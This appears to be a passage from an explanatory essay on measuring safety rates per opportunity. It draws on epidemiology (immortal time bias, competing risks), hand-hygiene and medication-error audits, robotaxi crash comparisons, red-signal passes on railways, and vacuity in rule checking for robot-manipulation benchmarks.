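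*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a study of 22,620 patients over 65 in Ontario who had been hospitalized with chronic lung disease. The study classed 11,481 of them as users of inhaled corticosteroids because they filled a prescription within 90 days of discharge. Over a year of follow-up, users had a 29% lower death rate after statistical adjustment. But a patient who filled the first prescription on day 80 had to survive until then to be counted as a user, while one who died on day 20 without filling one counted as a nonuser. How much of the 29% this explains depends on how long users waited to fill their prescriptions.

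*Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* reports that immortal time bias is increasingly evident despite decades of warnings, and attributes it to a mismatch between when patients become eligible for a study and when they are assigned to a group.

Evaluators of agents could easily make the same mistake. Suppose each run ends at the first violation, and engineers compare runs in which the agent asked the user for confirmation with runs in which it did not. If the agent asked at step 100, it had already completed 99 steps without a violation. A run that ended in a violation at step 20 counts as a run without a question, even if the agent would have asked later. Asking will therefore look protective even if it changes nothing. As with the drug, the solution is to count the steps before the question as steps without a question.

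The steps robot A spends stuck are a simpler problem. They aren't strictly immortal time bias, because nobody grouped the robots by something that happened later.

### Competing events

A patient who dies in a car crash can no longer die of leukemia, so epidemiologists call the crash a competing event. *Competing risks and the clinical community* explains that the cause-specific hazard, the momentary rate of one kind of event, applies only to people who have not yet had an event of any kind. These people make up the risk set.

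A software crash or a fall that ends an agent's run is a competing event because no violation can follow it. A time limit also rules out later violations in the run, but it is more like the end of a medical study, because the agent might have committed a violation if the evaluator had kept watching.

Competing events separate the rate among those still at risk from the cumulative incidence, which is the share of everyone who started and had the event by a given time. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling for estimation of the risk* gives the relation as

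F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) S(u) du

where F(t) is the cumulative incidence by time t, h(u) is the cause-specific hazard at time u, and S(u) is the probability of having had no event of any kind by then. A higher rate of competing events lowers S and therefore lowers F, even if h does not change.

Suppose two robots, C and D, each start 1,000 runs on a route with three doorways, and a run ends at the first violation or crash. Both robots break the rule on 10% of their doorway visits. C never crashes, but D crashes on another 40% of its visits, so only half of its runs that reach a doorway continue past it.

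| | Robot C | Robot D |
|---|---|---|
| Runs reaching the first doorway | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs reaching the second | 900 | 500 |
| Runs reaching the third | 810 | 250 |
| Total violations | 271 | 175 |
| Violations per visit | 10% | 10% |
| Runs with a violation | 27.1% | 17.5% |

D looks safer in the last row only because so many of its runs end early. A worse robot could also look safer than C. If it broke the rule on 15% of its visits and crashed on 45%, only 23.4% of its runs would contain a violation.

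The cumulative incidence still predicts how many of next month's runs will include a violation if the robot keeps crashing as it does now. If engineers fix the crashes and D still breaks the rule on 10% of its visits, 27.1% of its runs will include a violation, the same share as for C.

That forecast assumes the runs that crashed would otherwise have gone like the rest. If D tends to crash when it is approaching the doorway too fast to stop, the crashes have been removing its most dangerous runs, and a repaired D will do worse than 10%. We cannot tell from the unrepaired robot's records whether this is the case, because nobody saw how the crashed runs would have ended. Rothman makes a similar point about a 30-year study of domestic violence among 10,000 women. If a woman dies after 5 years without having been a victim, nobody can say whether she would have become one in the next 25.

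The distinction matters little when competing events are rare. Rothman's example is the 1954 trial of the Salk polio vaccine, which followed hundreds of thousands of schoolchildren for a year. So few children died of other causes that simple proportions were adequate. Simple proportions are also adequate for a short benchmark in which almost every run reaches the end.

### Counting occasions instead of time

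Some hospital measures, such as infections per catheter-day, divide by time at risk. Others divide by the number of occasions on which staff could do the right or wrong thing, which is closer to the per-opportunity violation rate.

The best known concerns hand cleaning. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Hand Hygiene Technical Reference Manual* (2009), lists five moments when health workers must clean their hands: before touching a patient, before a clean or sterile procedure, after a risk of contact with body fluids, after touching a patient, and after touching the patient's surroundings. Each is an "indication", a reason to clean. An opportunity arises when at least one indication applies, and it requires one cleaning. A nurse who goes straight from one patient to another has two indications, after the first patient and before the second, but only one opportunity. Compliance is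 then

compliance = cleanings performed at opportunities ÷ opportunities

and the remainder is a per-opportunity violation rate.

In a WHO example, an observer sees nine indications that form six opportunities, and four hand cleanings. Only three cleanings match an opportunity, so compliance is 50%. Counting all four would give 67% and reward a worker for cleaning at the wrong time.

Observers first look for an indication for hand hygiene, then record whether the worker cleaned their hands. They leave out moments they could not fully see, such as when a doctor approaches a bed but the observer missed what the doctor did beforehand. Visits without contact do not count either. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues, 2022) tested a monitoring system that recorded no opportunity when a worker entered the room but touched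 neither the patient nor the surroundings. Avoiding contact therefore does not change the compliance rate.

WHO also tells observers to withdraw from extreme situations such as emergency treatment. The published rates therefore describe ordinary care and may miss the moments when people are most likely to skip a cleaning.

Even in ordinary care, staff clean their hands more reliably at some opportunities than at others. Zand, Sanaei and colleagues (2025) observed intensive care staff in Iran for *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence*. When they observed openly, compliance was 84.6% after exposure to body fluids but only 22% after contact with a patient's surroundings. A ward's overall compliance therefore depends heavily on its mix of opportunities, so fair comparisons between wards need direct standardization, which reweights each ward's results to a common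 mix.

The usual denominator for medication error rates is the total opportunity for errors. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* defines this as the doses given plus the doses wrongly omitted. Without the omitted doses, a dose that a nurse forgot would not be counted as an opportunity or an error. *The impact of a hospital electronic prescribing and medication administration system* also requires that the researcher be able to judge whether the dose was correct. It counts each wrong dose once, however many errors it involves, so the error rate cannot exceed 100%.

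The error rate per dose can exceed 100% if researchers count every error separately. Mansouri, Moazzeni and colleagues (2024), in *How to get over with medication errors underestimation*, followed 25 nurses in a Tehran hospital as they prepared and gave 525 intravenous doses, and found 1,568 errors, a rate of 298%. The researchers also listed which of 17 types of error were possible for each drug. For cyclosporine, 10 were possible. Across all the doses, there were 5,347 potential errors, and 29.3% of them occurred.

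The narrower denominator changed which problems looked worst. Exposing a drug to light during infusion accounted for 1.2% of all errors (19 cases), but it happened in half of the 38 doses where it was possible. Giving the drug at the wrong speed was the most common error, with 329 cases in 525 chances (63%), but using the wrong volume of liquid to dissolve a powdered drug had a higher rate, with 231 cases in 253 chances (91%). Although about 60% of errors occurred while nurses were giving the drug, the rate per potential error was higher when preparing it (33.2%) than when giving it (27.1%).

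The method still weights every potential error equally, so a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong storage temperature. Its denominators are also small for rarely used drugs. Mansouri and colleagues saw no errors with linezolid, melphalan or etoposide, but they observed only six doses of the three drugs combined.

### How reliable the observers are

Trained observers can usually agree on what they see. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Casaroto and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.97 between their observers and an infection specialist over 189 hand-cleaning opportunities. In *Hands washing, glove use, and avoiding recontamination before aseptic procedures at birth*, a study of births in Zanzibar, three pairs of observers scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.73, the last below the study's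 target of 0.85. That study also discarded 127 of 914 opportunities because they came too soon after observation began. For medication errors, *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* reports 98.64% agreement, but its main measure left out doses given at the wrong time, partly because they are hard to observe.

Two methods can count nearly the same number of opportunities and still disagree on compliance. Casaroto and colleagues used an infrared camera system and a human observer side by side in a Brazilian intensive care unit. The observer counted 484 opportunities and the system 490, but the observer recorded 64.7% compliance and the system 70.6%.

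Observers can also bias the result by what they choose to watch. *Validity of hand hygiene compliance measurement by observation* (Jeanes, Coen and colleagues, 2019) reviews possible biases in such studies. Becker's ASC reported in *How valid is data from hand hygiene compliance measurement by observation* that all 71 studies in the review had selection bias, for example because observers worked only on weekdays or during the day.

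A more serious problem is that people clean their hands more often when someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method for measuring*, compared observed compliance in a German intensive care unit with data from dispensers that recorded every use. Staff complied at 70% of opportunities when a trained student watched and at an estimated rate of about 53% when unwatched. Dispenser use fell back to its earlier level as soon as the student left. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded compliance of 80% to 85% in the same unit over the years.

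The 53% figure is approximate. Dispensers count cleanings but not opportunities, so the estimate assumes that patients needed the same amount of care on watched and unwatched days. It also uses a reported 24% drop in dispenser use. The paper's averages, however, are 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the observer and 2.6 without, which imply a drop of one-third and would put unwatched compliance nearer 47%.

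Casaroto and colleagues' camera system did record opportunities. It measured 70.6% compliance while a human observer was present and 40.3% over 26,421 opportunities when no observer was there. They attribute the gap to the Hawthorne effect, but the observers were doctors in uniform who did not reveal what they were checking and believed the staff never found out. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between the short observed sessions and the rest of the day.

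Zand and colleagues found that overall compliance was almost the same under open observation (58.4%) as when nurses on the unit secretly kept records (60.3%). They suggest that intensive care staff are used to being watched or noticed the secret observers. But the two samples differed. Nurses made up 73.9% of the people observed openly and 48.9% of those observed secretly, and all the open observation took place during the day.

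Most earlier studies did find an effect. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites differences in compliance of 7 to 34 percentage points between open and secret observation. *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, professional recommendations updated in 2022, advises hospitals not to use open observation to determine compliance in routine care. Mansouri and colleagues took a similar precaution in a study of medication errors by telling the nurses that it was about the side effects of intravenous drugs.

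## Crashes per mile and the choice of denominator

A hospital observer can count the moments when staff should clean their hands, but nobody can count every moment when a driver might have crashed. Road-safety researchers therefore usually divide crashes by distance, which is easy to measure with an odometer. Exposure can also be measured in hours or trips, and the choice of measure can change who looks safest.

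Suppose a courier company carries parcels by light aircraft, by van and on foot. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Light aircraft | Van | On foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 200 mph | 30 mph | 3 mph |
| Average trip | 300 miles | 15 miles | 1 mile |
| Accidents per million miles | 1 | 5 | 60 |
| Accidents per million hours | 200 | 150 | 180 |
| Accidents per million trips | 300 | 75 | 60 |

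For the same set of accidents, the aircraft has the lowest rate per mile, the van the lowest per hour and walking the lowest per trip. The hourly rate is the per-mile rate multiplied by speed, and the per-trip rate is the per-mile rate multiplied by trip length. Walking has a low per-trip rate largely because people walk only short distances to deliver parcels. The per-mile rate is the one to use if a parcel has to go a fixed distance, but an employer who wants to know the risk of an eight-hour shift needs the hourly rate.

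The numerator has to match the denominator as well. If the denominator is the total miles driven by all vehicles, the numerator should count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Waymo, a US driverless taxi company, gives an example in which two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, which makes one crash, two crashed vehicles and 200 miles. A driverless taxi also covers 100 miles and hits a car from outside its fleet. Measured in crashes per mile, the taxi looks twice as dangerous as the humans, although it and each of the two human drivers crashed once in 100 miles. The error is easy to make with national statistics. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

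### Low-mileage bias

Crashes per mile is a fair way to compare people who drive different amounts only if crashes rise in proportion to distance. Janke (1991), in *Accidents, Mileage, and the Exaggeration of Risk*, found that they do not, and that assuming they do exaggerates the danger of groups that drive little, such as teenagers and the elderly. Low-mileage drivers tend to do much of their driving on congested city streets with two-way traffic, while high-mileage drivers do most of theirs on freeways, where driving is simpler and there are fewer crashes per mile.

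Suppose two equally good drivers each have 4 crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 per million on freeways.

| | Drives little | Drives a lot |
|---|---|---|
| City miles per year | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Freeway miles per year | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Expected crashes per year | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| Crashes per million miles | 3.25 | 1.6 |

The second driver travels five times as far but can expect only about two and a half times as many crashes. The first driver therefore looks twice as dangerous per mile, even though both have the same crash risk on any given road.

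*If you double your mileage do you double your accident risk* also reports that mileage affects the number of accidents less than people might think. One of its four possible explanations is the mix of roads. The others are that frequent drivers may be safer through practice, poor drivers may avoid driving, and people who drive a lot may take extra care because they know they are more exposed.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the first driver in the table increases to 20,000 miles a year, multiplying the old rate by the new distance predicts 0.065 crashes a year. If all the extra miles are on freeways, the correct forecast is 0.029. But if this driver had been driving little because of poor eyesight, their crash rate may be higher than average on every road, and 0.065 may be closer. The earlier forecast for delivery robot A has the same weakness, because it also multiplies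 an old rate by new exposure.

Researchers have disagreed about how much weight to give the bias. Staplin, Gish and Joyce (2008) urged caution in *'Low mileage bias' and related policy implications*, and Langford, Koppel and colleagues (2008) defended the bias in the same journal later that year, in *In defence of the 'low-mileage bias'*. One reason for caution is that drivers who estimate their own mileage can get it wrong. Suppose everyone drives 10,000 miles a year and crashes equally often, but half the drivers report 5,000 miles and half report 15,000. The first half will appear to crash three times as often per mile, so reporting errors alone can produce an apparent low-mileage bias. Automatic mileage logs remove that problem but don't correct for differences in the types of road people drive on.

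### How much driving a clean record needs

A driver with no crashes has a rate of zero after ten miles and after ten million. The longer record is better evidence, and a short calculation shows by how much. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of getting through m miles without one is e^(−λm). The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

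e^(−λm) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ m ≈ 3/m

A million miles without a crash is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 3 crashes per million miles, and 100 million miles without a crash is compatible with a rate of up to 3 per 100 million.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies nearly the same formula to deaths. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show the same for injuries with about 4 million injury-free miles. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone, but human drivers would average only 0.014 deaths over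 that distance.

A fleet with a perfect record needs the fewest miles to demonstrate its safety. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, because the relative margin of error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of events. If the fleet had the same death rate as human drivers, it would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, over about 400 years, to record 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before cars go on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

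The bound also applies to opportunities. A robot that has passed the doorway 300 times without a violation has a per-opportunity violation rate of at most about 1%. When n is small, 3/n is too rough, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives an upper bound of 26% after ten clean visits. A robot that has never reached the doorway could have any rate up to 100%, although its violation count is also zero.

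The calculation assumes a constant crash rate. Miles driven on empty desert roads therefore support claims only about such roads, and miles driven with last year's software count as evidence about this year's version only if the two versions drive alike.

### Waymo and human drivers

Robotaxis have now driven far enough for useful comparisons of crashes, but the evidence on deaths is still thin. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the latest independent study, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group. It compares Waymo cars with no human driver on board to human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways. The human figures combine police-reported crashes with federal estimates of miles driven, which total about 222 billion. The Waymo cars drove about 50 million miles.

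| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Hits another car from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another car hits it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
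| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The width of each interval depends almost entirely on the number of Waymo crashes, because the human data include hundreds of thousands of crashes. Three crashes with cyclists are too few to tell whether Waymo is better or worse than people at avoiding such crashes.

Nobody died in the Waymo crashes. At the human rate in the same data, average drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crash involvements in 50 million miles, and a one-in-three chance of having none. By the 3/m rule, having no fatal crashes over that distance rules out only rates above 6 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

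The result also depends on which incidents count as crashes. For most of the period, companies had to report to the federal government any contact that caused or might have caused damage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues read the report of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all companies, they answered yes or maybe for 159 of 736 crashes. Without that filter, Waymo would have 372 driverless crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human benchmark. That comparison would be very unfair to Waymo, but it shows how much the result depends on a subjective judgment. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest.

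Waymo supplied the mileage and filed the crash reports used in the study, though it did not write the study. US law requires companies to report crashes but not miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies do not volunteer their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them.

Waymo also publishes a more recent comparison of its own, covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%, from about 58 expected crashes to 3. A 95% interval around a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so even if the benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The figures for cyclists are clearer with the longer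 record, at 9 injury crashes against an expected 65. Waymo chose the outcomes and built the benchmarks, but it has published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and offers the underlying data for others to check.

Injury rates also depend on how many people are at risk in each crash. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an analysis of federal crash reports for automated driving systems, found that someone was hurt in 14% of crashes involving empty driverless cars, 44% of those involving driverless cars with passengers, and 66% of those involving human-driven vehicles. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk can benefit the public. However, it is not evidence of better driving, and the benefit shrinks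 if empty taxis add to traffic.

### Matching the place and the road

The human benchmark has to come from similar driving. Suppose, as before, that drivers have 4 crashes per million miles in the city and 1 on freeways. Freeways make up 95% of the miles they drive with an assistance system on and 30% of the miles they drive with it off. Even if the system has no effect on safety, they will have 1.15 crashes per million miles with it on and 3.1 with it off, which looks like a 63% improvement. The difference disappears if analysts compare freeway miles only with freeway miles, or reweight both sides to the same mix of roads.

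Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways, but they could not match conditions on the remaining streets. Roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes and 8% of human drivers' crashes, and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit or lighting, so we cannot tell whether Waymo's miles were easier or harder than the human ones.

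Waymo adjusts further for location by weighting the human crash rate in each part of a city by the distance its own cars drive there. This raises the benchmark if the cars drive mainly in dense, crash-prone districts. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. Waymo also corrects for unreported injury crashes, but this multiplies the rate by only about 1.5. Without that correction, its benchmark would still be about 3.6 times the IIHS one. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to location, since the IIHS researchers used the whole urbanized area, although the two benchmarks also differ in years and vehicle types. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 76% below the human rate in the IIHS figures and 90% below it in Waymo's own.

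The RAVE checklist (for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) sets out good practice for such studies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as requiring researchers to align crash outcomes with measures of exposure and to account for geography, road type and operating conditions. Its 15 authors include two of the three IIHS researchers and several people who also wrote Waymo's crash-rate papers, so the company being measured helped write the standard. Most of the advice would be the same whoever gave it, though. For example, the checklist recommends crashes per mile over miles per crash because equal gains in miles per crash can prevent very different shares of crashes. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash prevents a quarter of crashes, while going from 250,000 to 500,000 prevents half.

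### Why disengagements and crash reports do not rank companies

People have used two other public sources to assess companies that publish no comparable mileage. One is California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing autonomous cars listed their test miles and each time control passed from the automated system to a human. Disengagements per mile appear to rank the companies by safety.

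Lin and colleagues argue that disengagement rates are not a sound way to compare companies' safety. Companies choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so one that sends its cars into difficult streets to find faults will have more disengagements than one that repeats an easy loop. The historical disengagement reports also left out driving on private roads, some driving in other states and simulation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies. A disengagement is also not a violation. A nervous test driver can add to the count by taking over when there is no danger, and a car that would have hit something counts the same as one that merely hesitated.

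The other source is the Standing General Order, the federal rule that since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The reports are useful for spotting defects, but they may be incomplete or unverified, and they don't include mileage. Several reports can also describe the same crash, so Teoh and colleagues first had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. They then found 64 police-reportable driverless crashes for Waymo and 41 for Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Without Cruise's mileage, these counts do not show which company's cars had more crashes per mile.

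Companies' towing practices also affect the crash reports. Operators tow any automated car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, although the automated car was usually stationary when hit. If any tow makes a crash "serious", backing crashes look about ten times as common among serious driverless crashes as among serious human ones. If only tows of the other vehicle count, none of the driverless backing crashes are serious.

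Lin and colleagues argue, without new crash data, that anyone who compares systems should first state the ability being measured, the opportunities for failure, the conditions of use and who controlled the data. Their point about data access poses a problem for critics of company studies, because the operator often holds the only good record of exposure.

### Estimating exposure from the crashes themselves

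Analysts can sometimes adjust for exposure without mileage data. Janke suggested one such method, induced exposure, as a better correction than distance. Analysts using it assume that drivers who are hit through no fault of their own are roughly a random sample of who is on the road. If a group makes up 10% of those drivers and 20% of the drivers at fault, its members cause about twice as many collisions as their share of traffic would predict.

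Jang used this approach on rear-end crashes that met a severity threshold. Among human drivers, each such crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), so they were hit about eight times for every time they hit someone else. The method needs no mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports.

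The ratio assumes that being hit is proportional to exposure. A car that brakes abruptly will be hit more often, which lowers its ratio without making it better at avoiding the car in front. The IIHS mileage data allow a rough check. Waymo's cars struck another car from behind in 2 crashes and were struck in 13, a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's figure. Per mile, however, other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. Abrupt braking would have the opposite effect, which suggests that the ratio, if anything, understates Waymo's advantage. The check is weak because the interval for the 40% reduction just includes zero, and the two studies share much of their crash data.

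A related method compares the mix of crash types. Jang found that the single-vehicle share of crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. But that share can also fall because other crashes become more common. If a fleet's cars began stopping suddenly in traffic and were hit from behind twice as often, their single-vehicle share would drop even if they hit just as many lampposts. The IIHS rates are more informative here because they count crashes per mile, and they show 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes for Waymo.

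### Red signals

Event-based exposure replaces miles with the number of occasions when a particular kind of accident could happen. For a collision at a junction, these might be the times another vehicle crosses the car's path, so a car that drives 100 miles on an empty road has had no such occasions. This is the per-opportunity violation rate applied to transport, and the main difficulty is counting the occasions.

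On British railways, a train passing a red signal without permission is called a signal passed at danger, or SPAD. Most SPADs are overruns of a few meters, but a long one can put the train in the path of another. The article *2025*, from the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, reports 294 SPADs in a year. Most researchers had either left such counts unadjusted or divided them by train mileage. Zhao, Stow and Harrison, in *A method for classifying red signal approaches using train operational data*, set out to count the red signals that trains had to stop at, because a driver can fail to stop only at those signals.

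The signaling system logs when a train enters and leaves each section of track and when the signal at the end changes, but not the train's position within the section or its speed. The researchers therefore worked out whether each train had time to stop before the signal cleared, assuming that trains brake at 3% of gravitational acceleration and halt 12 meters short of the signal. One section in the Merseyrail area is 1,600 meters long, and trains enter it at about 50 mph. If its signal clears within 76 seconds of a train entering, a train braking normally cannot have stopped yet. After about 109 seconds, the train should be standing at the signal. The researchers class clearing times in between as possible stops.

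The researchers applied the method to 74 million approaches to 9,386 signals in 2014 and 2015. About 5% were genuine red approaches. In another 5%, the train entered the section while the signal was red, but the signal cleared before the train had to stop, so there was no opportunity for a SPAD. Observations from the driver's cab at 118 signals and speed recordings from 35 stops all agreed with the method, but these samples are tiny. The section length or entry speed was missing for 38% of the approaches that began under a red signal, so the researchers classified those with a cruder statistical rule that matched the main method 84% of the time.

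The share of red approaches was between 3% and 12% in half of the signaling areas. It was below 5% at most individual signals but above 90% at some, probably those at station platforms and depot exits. Two drivers with the same mileage can therefore approach very different numbers of red signals.

*At the limit?* (Harrison, Stow and colleagues, 2022) uses such counts to estimate how reliably train drivers stop. Drivers pass a red signal about once in 43,000 red approaches. If 5% of all approaches are red, that is about once in 860,000 signals of any color, a rate that would fall if dispatchers gave trains more green signals, even if drivers were no better at stopping. The paper concludes that drivers are close to the accepted limits of human performance, which suggests that further gains will have to come mainly from changes to the system around them. It also finds higher error rates among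 freight drivers than passenger drivers. Meeting more red signals cannot by itself explain this difference, because the rate is calculated per red approach, but heavy freight trains may be harder to stop.

A rate per red approach still treats every red signal as equally hard to obey. In one British case, a court acquitted a driver years later, when new evidence showed that trains had passed the same signal at danger four times before. Separate counts for each signal could reveal such a signal, which a national average would hide. RSSB offers the industry a tool with these counts, but it covers only about a third of the network's signals.

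The method's denominator leaves out violations, which would be dangerous to copy. It counts a red approach only if the train stopped, and it classifies trains that ran through a red signal as data errors. At a rate of one in 43,000, the omission is harmless. But Robot A, which broke the rule on five of its ten visits to the doorway, would have a violation rate of 100% instead of 50%, because its five violations would be divided by the five other visits instead of all ten.

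## Violations per opportunity

The red-signal rule states when it applies: if the signal is red, stop. Many safety requirements have the same form, "whenever P happens, Q must follow". Each occurrence of P is then an opportunity, and the agent commits a violation if Q does not follow. For a rule with N opportunities and V violations across all runs,

per-opportunity violation rate = V/N

Dividing total violations by total opportunities gives more weight to runs with more opportunities. If an agent breaks the rule at the only opportunity in one run and keeps it at all nine in another, its rate is 1/10, or 10%. Averaging the two runs' rates would give 50%, and a run with no opportunities would have no rate to average.

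Safety engineers have long used this ratio for people. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook on human error in power plants defines the human error probability as the number of errors of one kind divided by the number of opportunities workers had to make them. Earlier reports also called this the human error rate, but the handbook avoids that name because some readers expect a rate to involve time.

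Counting opportunities takes some care even when the rule is simple. Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti (2015), in *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models*, check records of business processes against rules such as "activity a must be followed at some point by activity b". In the record a, b, a, c, the rule applies twice and is broken once, so V/N is 1/2. In the record a, a, b, c, the single b satisfies the rule for both occurrences of a, so V/N is 0/2. The WHO's method for hand hygiene counts two reasons for the same cleaning as one opportunity, so applying it to the second record would presumably give 0/1.

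### Rules that hold because nothing happened

The record b, b, c, d satisfies the rule that every a must be followed by a later b, because it contains no a. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and an agent that never reaches a hazard gets a clean record in the same way. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) avoids the problem by classifying each record as a violation, a satisfaction or a vacuous satisfaction. In V/N, a vacuous run adds nothing to the violations (V) or the opportunities (N).

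If P never happens in any run, V/N is 0/0. Burattin and colleagues describe an earlier pair of metrics, the violation ratio and the fulfillment ratio, both of which equal zero in this case. A reader who sees only the violation ratio would take the zero for a perfect score, but the fulfillment ratio reveals the problem, because the two otherwise add up to 100%.

Hardware engineers encountered vacuous satisfaction when they began to prove mathematically that chip designs met their specifications. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* cites a report that about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new design, and that these passes always point to a real problem. Engineers can detect vacuous passes by making the specification harder to satisfy and checking it again. For example, they can take "every request is eventually followed by a grant" and replace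 "a grant" with something impossible. If the system still passes, it never received a request.

Ball and Kupferman distinguish two explanations for such a pass. Under strong vacuity, the system cannot produce the triggering event, so someone should re-examine the system or the specification. Under weak vacuity, the event did not occur in the tests, and more tests may be needed. Commercial verification tools now check for vacuity as standard, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but nothing equivalent exists for the commands and test suites that developers use to check software agents' work. For example, a check that requires every test to pass will accept an agent's code if the test suite is empty.

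Vacuous runs can make up much of a robot's apparent safety. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, count a run as engaged once any part of the robot's arm touches an object relevant to the task. They then split the violation rate:

share of runs with a violation = share of runs engaged × share of engaged runs with a violation

Three policies with no training on the benchmark's household tasks committed no violation in 78% to 83% of runs, but they completed at most 1.8% of tasks. They never touched a relevant object in half to four-fifths of those violation-free runs. In the runs where they did touch one, they committed a violation 30% to 54% of the time.

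The researchers then trained each policy on safe demonstrations. For π0.5, engagement rose from 41% to 84% of runs, while the share of engaged runs with a violation fell from 54% to 21%. Its overall violation rate fell from 22.3% to 17.5%. The other two policies also had violations in a smaller share of engaged runs, but training made them look more dangerous when judged by violations per episode, because their overall violation rates rose from 16.7% to 23.8% for π0 and from 16.8% to 37.3% for SmolVLA.

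However, engaged runs are a coarse denominator, because a run in which the robot touches a cup once counts the same as one in which it picks up ten plates.

### How SafeManip counts opportunities

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) counts the individual moments when a rule applies, which it calls triggered events. Its benchmark monitors simulated robot arms for eight kinds of hazard. The table gives a simplified example rule for each kind.

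| Hazard | Opportunity | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp stability | The robot grasps an object | The object does not slip before release |
| Release stability | A grasp ends | The object comes to rest within 5 seconds |
| Action onset | The robot starts a skill, such as picking up or placing | The path is clear and the target is stable |
| Containment | The robot starts to transfer food or liquid | The contents settle in the right container within 5 seconds |
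| Enclosure and access | The gripper enters a cabinet or appliance | The door is fully open |
| Mechanism safety | A moving door or drawer hits an obstacle | The robot starts to back off within 5 seconds |
| Cross-contamination | The robot touches raw food | It touches nothing clean until sanitized |
| Collision and contact | The robot touches something it should not | The contact ends within 1 second |

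The rules are written in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), a formal language for statements about a sequence of moments that comes to an end. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The basic rule for grasps is

always (object grasped → (grasp stable until object released))

Software translates each rule into an automaton, a machine that is in one of a few states and may change state at each step of the run. The grasp automaton starts in a ready state. It moves to a waiting state when the robot grasps an object and returns to ready when the robot releases the object cleanly. If the object slips first, the automaton moves to a violated state.

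A standard automaton would stay in the violated state until the end of the run, so it could show that the robot broke the rule but not how often or for how long. Huang and colleagues therefore pair each rule with a recovery condition. Once the robot meets that condition, the monitor returns to its ready state, which they call re-arming, and can record another violation.

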